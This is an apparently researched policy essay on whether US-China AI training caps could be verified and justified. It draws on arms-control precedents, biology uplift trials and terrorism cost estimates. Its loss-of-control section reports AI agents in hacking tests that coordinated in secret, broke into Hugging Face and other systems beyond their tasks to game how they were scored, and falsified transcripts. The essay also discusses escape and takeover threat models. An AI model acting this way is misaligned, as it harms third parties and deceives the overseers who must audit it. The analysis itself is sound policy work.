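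The study covers 24 technologies in 29 episodes, counting a technology again when its properties changed. Five episodes fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space systems since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke.

Over time, military uses became harder to distinguish from civilian ones for satellites and easier for rockets. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs and were easy to tell apart, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses both depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets once armies put them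 in underground silos, and agreements followed.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors need close access. But the technology is not widespread, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would make an attack on the country less likely.

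The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only five cases, which Vaynman and Volpe classified themselves, already knowing the outcomes. Governments may also have had little interest in limiting drones or cyber weapons in the first place.

### Both tests applied to a training cap

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail, because the difference between a military system and a civilian one may lie deep in its code and AI is spreading through armies and economies alike. They suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess, and accept that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. States might tolerate that for hacking, but a late response would be little help against an AI system that nobody could switch off.

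A training cap avoids part of the problem because nobody would have to tell military AI from civilian AI. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option in a footnote. The powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles so that inspectors didn't have to tell a future army truck from a farmer's, but the civilian economy would have lost too much. A cap on the largest training runs would also sacrifice some civilian benefits to make inspection easier, though fewer than a ban on all vehicles would have. The lower the cap, the more civilian benefits it would sacrifice.

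Inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips. Large data centres are as visible as battleships, but a battleship took years to build, and a training run may take 100 days. In the example above, this shorter time corresponds to a higher chance that each attempt succeeds before anyone notices.

Data centres also hold company secrets, customers' records and sometimes government work, so the risk from disclosure is high. The best hope is probably a check that reveals one fact and nothing else, like the sensor at the missile factory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a proposal in which auditors send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditors learn nothing about the content of its work.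 It might also be doing something legal, so the test could only identify chips for further checks.

Some dangers require stricter checks than others. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter less when everyone has some. By the same reasoning, a cap aimed at terrorist uplift could work with fairly loose inspection, since a state gains little by cheating. A cap aimed at superintelligence would need very tight inspection if governments believed that one secret training run could bring dominance. They would have less reason to cheat if they thought that they too would lose control of the resulting system.

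Iraq's experience also counts against combining inspections with threats of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attacks on data centres will push rivals to accept inspectors. But inspectors would learn where the chips are and how the power and cooling work, which is what a saboteur needs to know. A government facing such threats might well keep inspectors out, as Saddam did, even if it had nothing to hide.

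### How far the precedents reach

Nuclear weapons are the usual model for AI treaties, but Fujimoto and Benz list three ways in which they differ from AI: governments rather than companies built them, they need large physical plants whereas AI is digital, and they developed over decades, which gave negotiators time to catch up. Belfield disputes the second difference for the largest models. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips. This concentration favours a cap on training, although it does nothing about models that already exist. Hatz also reports two problems that nuclear inspectors never had: chips give off no radiation, and the release of a trained model's weights has no parallel in nuclear history.

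A more basic difficulty is that there are few cases to study. Failed talks leave fewer traces than signed treaties, so the known cases lean toward success. We also can't test whether the United States would have renounced biological weapons in 1969 if its president had feared them but had no nuclear weapons. Hatz reviews works that describe the same problem with nuclear history, which happened only once and so can't be compared with another case.

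Past agreements offer even less evidence about loss of control, because no earlier weapon seemed able to escape its owners on its own. Biological weapons are the nearest example, and they led to one genuine renunciation and one enormous secret programme. Germs can spread uncontrolled, but an AI could also rent servers and mislead inspectors. Those abilities might make governments more willing to accept a limit on AI, but they would also make a breach harder to contain.

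## Terrorist weapons uplift and whether a cap would answer it

Every government fears a terrorist with a pathogen, and none loses power when terrorists can't get help from AI. Rival states therefore wouldn't gain much by cheating on an agreement to prevent such help.

Writers from both countries express this fear in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays the Brookings Institution published from the unofficial dialogue it has run with Tsinghua University since 2019. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese participants, sees "highly overlapping threat perceptions" and a common interest in preventing misuse. The two governments discussed a protocol on the same subject in May 2026.

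But a training cap would restrict far more than AI's help to terrorists, and states want most of what large training runs produce. Whether the fear of terrorism justifies that loss depends first on how much AI helps terrorists get weapons.

### Trials with novices and experts

AI has outperformed most specialists on written tests since early 2025. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

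Novices can use much of this knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions and 47 with science backgrounds did programming tasks, using either AI models or only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Almost 90 per cent reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, the models scored higher on their own than when novices used them.

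Laboratory work is harder to learn from a screen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, without the companies' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received any teaching apart from training in safety and in using AI.

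Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the results, they estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI reduced success) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. Because only nine people finished the core tasks, the trial can't distinguish a useless assistant from one that doubles the success rate. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had far fewer participants and is even less conclusive.

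Bad advice caused some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. For one task, the notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used materials and a method that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as having chosen the right materials, and because only 12 succeeded, poor lab technique looked like the main obstacle. With the lower count, success at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 per cent instead of 21. The paper also reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

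That makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models. A repeat would take time, since METR notes that the original took four people over a year. Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity group that took part in the reanalysis, also warn against relying on terrorists' inexperience. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) write in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

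Other recent studies tested planning instead of laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study, analysed plans written by 527 non-experts for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some wrote a plan with an unreleased AI model, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

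To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the grading scale in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four, although experts rated the model's instructions expert-level in 19 per cent of the AI-assisted biological plans. Amazon then added safety training and filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds.

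Open-weight models have had less testing. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial of Beam, the company's American open-weight model, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Neither model gave material help with biology, but the trial involved no laboratory work and was too small to detect a modest effect.

People with training may gain more from AI than novices. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning exercises with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, though even their best plans were not fully workable. No published trial seems to have tested whether AI helps experienced biologists in the laboratory, which may matter more than whether it helps beginners. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many older test questions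 are no longer informative, and that models' recent gains are concentrated in hard tasks thought to bear on real risks.

No trial can measure how likely an attack is. The novices in the 2025 trial were given a fully equipped laboratory, while a terrorist would have to find equipment and materials without attracting attention. But a terrorist might also have more than eight weeks and a better model. Amazon's participants never carried out their plans, so the experts could only estimate whether the plans would work.

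How much AI helps also depends on the type of attacker. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone attackers mainly gain information and troubleshooting advice, while an organised group can pool its members' skills and turn the same advice into a working operation. Insiders may already have a laboratory and permission to use it, and can get round checks meant for outsiders. A trial with undergraduates therefore provides little evidence about groups or insiders.

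### What criminals already do with open models

Hacking requires no laboratory, so it gives an early idea of what malicious people do once AI is good enough to help them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers combine widely available hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models", or buy access to other models from illegal resellers. They reportedly used one of the tools, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October.

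So far the attacks exploit familiar weaknesses. The main change is that attackers can search for them faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost. The agency thinks ordinary security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, and that they are noisy enough to detect easily, at least for now.

A cap on the largest training runs would have done little to stop these attacks, because the attackers didn't need the largest models. To stop them, governments would have had to set the cap well below the frontier before companies trained the models now in use. Rival states also have a weaker shared interest here than in biology, because a government can direct hackers at its rivals but can't confine an epidemic to them. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

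### Remedies that leave training alone

The same training run that makes a model useful to a terrorist also makes it useful to everyone else. For example, OpenAI has used AI to improve a laboratory method for joining pieces of DNA, one that medical researchers use all the time. Under a cap, states would also give up progress in programming, mathematics and every other subject the model would have learned.

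Governments and companies can deny terrorists help in several ways without giving that up. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, though models still answer some of these and refuse some harmless ones. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Developers can also reserve the most sensitive biological help for researchers whose identity and purpose they have checked, which would spare legitimate scientists many of the mistaken refusals.

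A company that runs a model on its own computers can also watch for misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). A check on credentials alone might have let these trained people through. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases and points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily. She also finds gaps in how companies that make synthetic DNA screen customers' orders. Better screening would make an attack harder whichever model the attacker had used, if any.

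All of these safeguards on the model depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Part of the remedy is therefore to secure weights well against theft and not to publish those of models that could seriously help terrorists.

The Brookings essays propose measures of this kind. Kyle Chan suggests common safety guidelines for American and Chinese models, so that terrorists can't switch to the less careful country's AI. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, and to set up hotlines for a crisis in which an attacker tries to make one country blame the other. Michael O'Hanlon adds checks on people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis tools, though he doubts any of this will be enough while the major powers deploy advanced technologies against one another.

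Neither Chinese writer wants the shared fear to lead to a limit on AI development. Qi Haotian would strengthen institutions, regulation and technical safeguards "rather than imposing broad limitations on capability diffusion". He worries that broad restrictions would hold back legitimate research and widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Zheng writes that the aim of cooperation "is not to constrain each other's AI development" but to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors. Resolution 1540 took the same approach to nuclear weapons, and a cap would clearly depart from it.

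Qi's objection could also apply to a ban on publishing powerful models, which would be the most useful of the narrower remedies. The ban would hurt China more than the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Two governments with the same fear could therefore disagree even about a remedy much milder than a cap.

### Weighing the remaining harm against the training forgone

A training cap is justified only if the harm that remains after safeguards exceeds the value of the training that countries would give up. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a standard formula for the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, which multiplies the rate of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and the severity of a success. They think AI help with planning will probably raise both the rate of attempts and their chance of success. They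 are less sure about severity, because the physical obstacles to a large attack remain.

Suppose terrorists make 20 serious attempts a year with AI's help, and a success costs the world $500 billion. If further training raised the chance of success by half a percentage point per attempt, the extra expected harm would be 20 × 0.005 × $500 billion, or $50 billion a year. Let the training that a cap would forbid be worth $30 billion a year. (All these figures are illustrative.)

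If developers keep their models secure and the safeguards stop 95 per cent of the extra harm, $2.5 billion of harm remains. A cap would give up $30 billion to prevent it. If developers instead publish the weights, anyone can strip out the refusals, and no company can watch what users do. If DNA screening and police work still stop 20 per cent of the harm, $40 billion remains, so a cap would be better than doing nothing.

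Governments could also forbid publication of the weights but allow the training. If that cost $5 billion a year in lost openness and competition, and $2.5 billion of harm remained, the total would be $7.5 billion, compared with $30 billion for the cap. Open-weight release is therefore a strong reason to forbid publishing some models, but it does not yet justify a cap on training.

### When a cap would be the better choice

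A publication ban might fail because an employee could steal the weights, or a company in a country outside the agreement could publish an equally capable model. If the chance of such a failure is L, the expected harm in the example is 40L + 2.5(1 − L) billion dollars. With the $5 billion cost of the ban added, the total passes $30 billion when L is above 60 per cent.

An engineered pandemic could cost far more than $500 billion. Suppose it would cost $20 trillion, but is so difficult to cause that AI adds only a twentieth of a percentage point to the chance that each attempt succeeds:

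| | Large attack | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one success | $500 billion | $20 trillion |
| Extra chance of success per attempt | 0.5 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Yearly harm left by strong safeguards | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly harm left after free release | $40 billion | $160 billion |
| Leak risk above which a cap beats a publication ban | 60% | 10% |

With a pandemic at stake, a 10 per cent chance of a leak is enough to favour the cap. Many security experts would probably put the chance higher for a model that several companies in rival countries could build. The true threshold may be lower, because the example counts only one year of harm from a leak, while published weights stay available permanently. But the example also assumes that a cap would prevent all the extra harm and cost nothing to enforce. If the cap prevented only half of that harm,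 the threshold would be much higher.

Strong safeguards could fail the test even without leaks. In the pandemic example, they would leave more than $30 billion of harm a year if AI added over 0.15 percentage points, three times the table's figure, to each attempt's chance of success. No trial is nearly precise enough to detect such a change. In the 2025 laboratory trial, one more person finishing would have changed a group's success rate by 1.3 percentage points. So two governments could read all the available evidence carefully and still disagree about whether the test favours a cap.

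Containing a dangerous model might also cost much more than $5 billion a year. Barnett argues that once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run it, either to detect forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or to confirm that the chips were running only approved models. Preventing the training mostly means watching large clusters, which he considers far cheaper. If containment cost $40 billion a year in the example, a cap would be the better choice even with perfect containment.

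This argument applies only to models that are catastrophically dangerous. Barnett would let people continue to use existing models because he doesn't consider them that dangerous, and the trials so far give no reason to disagree. A cap set early enough to avoid the burden of containment would also block some models that would have turned out to be harmless.

Terrorism is a good reason for a cap mainly when governments expect both that the next models would substantially help terrorists cause a pandemic and that they will lose control of the weights. If they expect a leak but think the models would help only with smaller attacks, they can usually do better by restricting publication and accepting some risk. If they fear a pandemic but trust their security, they can focus on safeguards, unless the models would help so much that even a small failure rate is intolerable.

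### How low the cap would have to be

Suppose models trained with 10^25 FLOP give dangerous help with biology. Training one would take about 2,900 chips like Nvidia's H100, running for 100 days at 40 per cent efficiency. A cap just below 10^25 FLOP would forbid any new model on the scale of Grok 4, which used about 50 times as much compute.

With compute needs halving every 8.4 months, the cap would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and about 7 × 10^22 after five. Twenty of the same chips could reach the five-year cap in 100 days. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but they could hardly look for every room with 20 chips. Someone could also get round the cap by fine-tuning an existing open-weight model on biology.

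Governments could use the extra time from a cap to work on vaccines, disease surveillance and better screening of DNA orders, but they could do this work without one.

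## Loss-of-control incidents and how governments read them

An AI system that has stopped obeying its operators is no use to their government, and it can do damage in any country with an internet connection. Restricting access to a model is an easier way to guard against terrorists than capping training, but it doesn't help if the model's own developers can't control it. People looking for common ground between Washington and Beijing therefore name loss of control more often than any other danger. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged both governments to focus on loss of control in talks planned for that September.

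### Overreach, escape and takeover

"Loss of control" can mean at least three things. One is overreach, in which an agent exceeds its instructions. For example, an agent told to pass a test might break into another company's computers to find out how the examiners score it. Its operators can usually stop it once they notice.

Loss of control can also mean escape, in which a system spreads to machines its operators don't run and resists being shut down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a related danger, "rogue deployment" inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise. The most extreme meaning is takeover by a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues think could end in human extinction.

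The argument from common interest is strongest for takeover, because no government would keep its power through one. It also applies to escape, since a government would need foreign help to find copies running on servers abroad. Overreach looks more like an industrial accident, which other countries usually leave to the company's home country. The best-documented incidents of 2026 were all overreach, so they give the argument weaker support.

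A training cap would also address some of the three kinds of loss of control better than others. It could prevent a takeover by stopping anyone from building the system, but it would do little about overreach by models that companies have already trained. Negotiators might not notice that they mean different things by "loss of control". The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has noted that the phrase has many definitions in China.

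### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while the company was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

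Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but went ahead, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

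The activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, whereas an escaped system would have continued. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, which makes such records less reliable for governments trying to learn what an AI system has done.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, so human error explains at least part of what happened. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth, from January, until it came across more transcripts in August. A wider search of about 481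 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia is a US ally, but if the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials there might well have taken the breach for American espionage.

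OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after the July disclosures, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. In early September, Nolan (2026) still reported a partial pause at Anthropic in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October, it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Companies can evidently pause training when alarmed by an incident, but OpenAI's pauses in August and September each lasted two weeks or less. They therefore reduced the American lead over China only slightly, and provide little evidence that a company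 would accept a long pause.

### What an incident can prove to a government

These incidents show that companies sometimes fail to control their current models, but not that a larger model would be uncontrollable, which a government would need to believe before it gave up larger models for good.

Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that much larger models will be uncontrollable whatever their developers do. It thinks an incident like the one at Hugging Face had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if that is true, and a 60 per cent chance if it is false, because careless companies have accidents with controllable technology too. After the incident, the government should raise its estimate from 10 to about 14 per cent. An increase of a few points can matter to a government that is close to the level of risk at which restraint becomes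 worthwhile.

But a government that already considered American companies reckless might have put the 60 per cent figure at 85. It should then raise its estimate only to 10.5 per cent. A suspicious rival learns very little about the technology from the incident, because it can already explain the incident by the companies' recklessness.

A proper investigation could help separate the explanations. The Decoder reported that METR wants incident inquiries to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. If bad training incentives caused the misbehaviour, a government could reasonably expect engineers to correct them. Misbehaviour that appeared suddenly as models grew would be much better evidence for a cap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of such sudden changes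 among the limitations of its analysis.

In October, METR staff reviewed that analysis in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or habits that their developers don't want. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

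The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. If the review's judgement is right, the risk will rise as models improve. That is a better argument for a training cap than any of the incidents, because a cap would help preserve the limits on ability that now keep the risk low. A government could also conclude that companies should fix their safeguards before training the next generation, which would require a delay but not a permanent cap.

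The margin may already be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### What company leaders proposed in September

Calls for a slowdown had begun before the break-in. In June, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing down, Fortune (2026) reported. The statement didn't specify what those tools should be.

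On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since roughly the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. In October, Google found no significant acceleration in its own research, which casts some doubt on this claim, at least for the industry as a whole. The second reason is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

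This argument depends on safeguards improving more slowly than hacking ability, and Amodei wants to use the extra time to prevent that. The argument would hold even if larger models were no harder to control, because a swarm could be as obedient as the one in July and still be more dangerous if it were much better at hacking.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

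*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists four possible international agreements, from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release. They could set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which, according to the paper, would require each country to give up relatively little strategic advantage. Or they could substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, which might mean a pause.

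Other company leaders endorsed the essay within hours, though in much vaguer terms. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes their posts. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", said this didn't mean stopping, and promised to admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

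None of these statements proposed a fixed ceiling on training compute. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The company leaders were asking for slower AI development with the United States still in the lead.

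Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which is between about three and eight months, depending on the measure. The rest of the time would have to come from an agreement with Beijing.

Critics questioned the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the proposal was a bid to capture regulators. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would decide how fast everyone could advance, and Beijing could make the same objection.

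### Accidents or negligence

American authorities mostly treated the incidents as failures by companies. On 3 September the sponsors of three state AI laws called the incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders accused AI companies of breaking promises, including Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures. He was also pushing for a mandatory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, both far closer to a training cap than anything the company leaders proposed.

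The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

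State attorneys general had already opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News.

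A negligence claim assumes that the company could have done better. If California is right, the obvious remedies are stronger safeguards, inspections and damages, none of which requires limiting training. A Chinese official could cite the lawsuit as evidence that the problem is with OpenAI rather than AI in general.

However, competition may itself cause negligence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. If they are right, suing one company will make it more careful only until further care would put it behind its rivals. A limit on all companies would reduce the pressure to be less careful.

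### The case for starting with loss of control

The Center for American Progress argues that talks between the American and Chinese governments require only that both understand how bad losing control of AI could be, not that they trust each other. It expects the Chinese Communist Party to care because a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the party's rule. It suggests that American officials begin by briefing their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and answering their questions.

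It then proposes five outcomes for the talks: an emergency line for AI safety concerns, a narrow definition of the threats that would justify slowing down, a regular working group, a commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. None of the five would limit training, though the definition could later be used to trigger a limit.

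The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing probably thinks it has its own companies under control, and that the greatest danger comes from an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. Many Americans hold the opposite view. Sacks and others warned in September that if American companies slowed down, adversaries without the same safety concerns would catch up. Each government may therefore fear loss of control and conclude that the other one should stop.

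Better control techniques also make racing more attractive. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their techniques because, it argues, these give nobody a lasting competitive advantage. But suppose two states are holding back because each thinks racing alone would carry a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe, and each would race if that risk were below 10 per cent. If shared techniques cut the risk to 8 per cent, both start racing, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from zero to about 15 per cent, assuming the two projects' risks are independent. This problem arises only if states are holding back. Nobody is at present, so better techniques would make the existing race safer.

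The reply to both objections is that neither government can verify the other's competence. OpenAI invited investigators in, gave them more than a thousand transcripts and answered their questions, but the investigators still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. American and Chinese inspectors could hardly expect better access to each other's companies. Publishing a control technique also doesn't prove that anyone uses it. The skill of Chinese companies' engineers matters less when those companies release open-weight models, because anyone can then run the models badly.

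Governments that trust their own AI projects but distrust their rivals' can still have reason to reach an agreement. Suppose each government puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent from its own project and 30 per cent from its rival's. As before, a catastrophe costs 1,000 and gaining or losing the lead is worth 100. Each government then expects to gain 80 by racing alone, so neither will hold back just because the other promises to. But each also expects to lose about 314 in a mutual race, mostly through the other's mistakes, so preventing that race is worth far more than the 30 it was worth in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors would also need to catch only about a fifth of cheats in time to deter cheating, instead of nearly three-quarters.

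A compute limit suits two governments that each believe the other might lose control of its AI, because inspectors can count chips without judging anyone's engineers. But if either government stopped believing this, the agreement would lose most of its value to that government, and inspectors would have to catch many more cheats.

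## What American and Chinese officials and experts have said and agreed

The American and Chinese governments have reached four understandings about AI since November 2024. None limits AI training, and neither government has given up anything it was known to want.

### Four understandings in two years

Presidents Biden and Xi reached the earliest agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The danger was that a machine might start a nuclear war, for example by misidentifying a test launch as an attack. Neither country had shown any wish to hand over that decision, so neither gave up much by agreeing. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that the statement still took more than a year to negotiate, and that one obstacle was that such talks would create a divide between China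 and Russia.

Officials and experts had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks more generally. The Americans called it "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The meeting produced no significant results. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complained that more than two years later the governments still hadn't held another official dialogue on AI.

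President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder reported for Reuters. Neither government has said what the protocol requires. China's vaguer announcement came five days later. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman confirms that the governments will hold a dialogue and talks about promoting AI and improving its governance, but does not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

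To prepare for Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two governments held the first talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the summit the White House announced the channel and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The main danger with such incidents is that one side will mistake the other's accident for an attack. But Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't say what would count as an incident.

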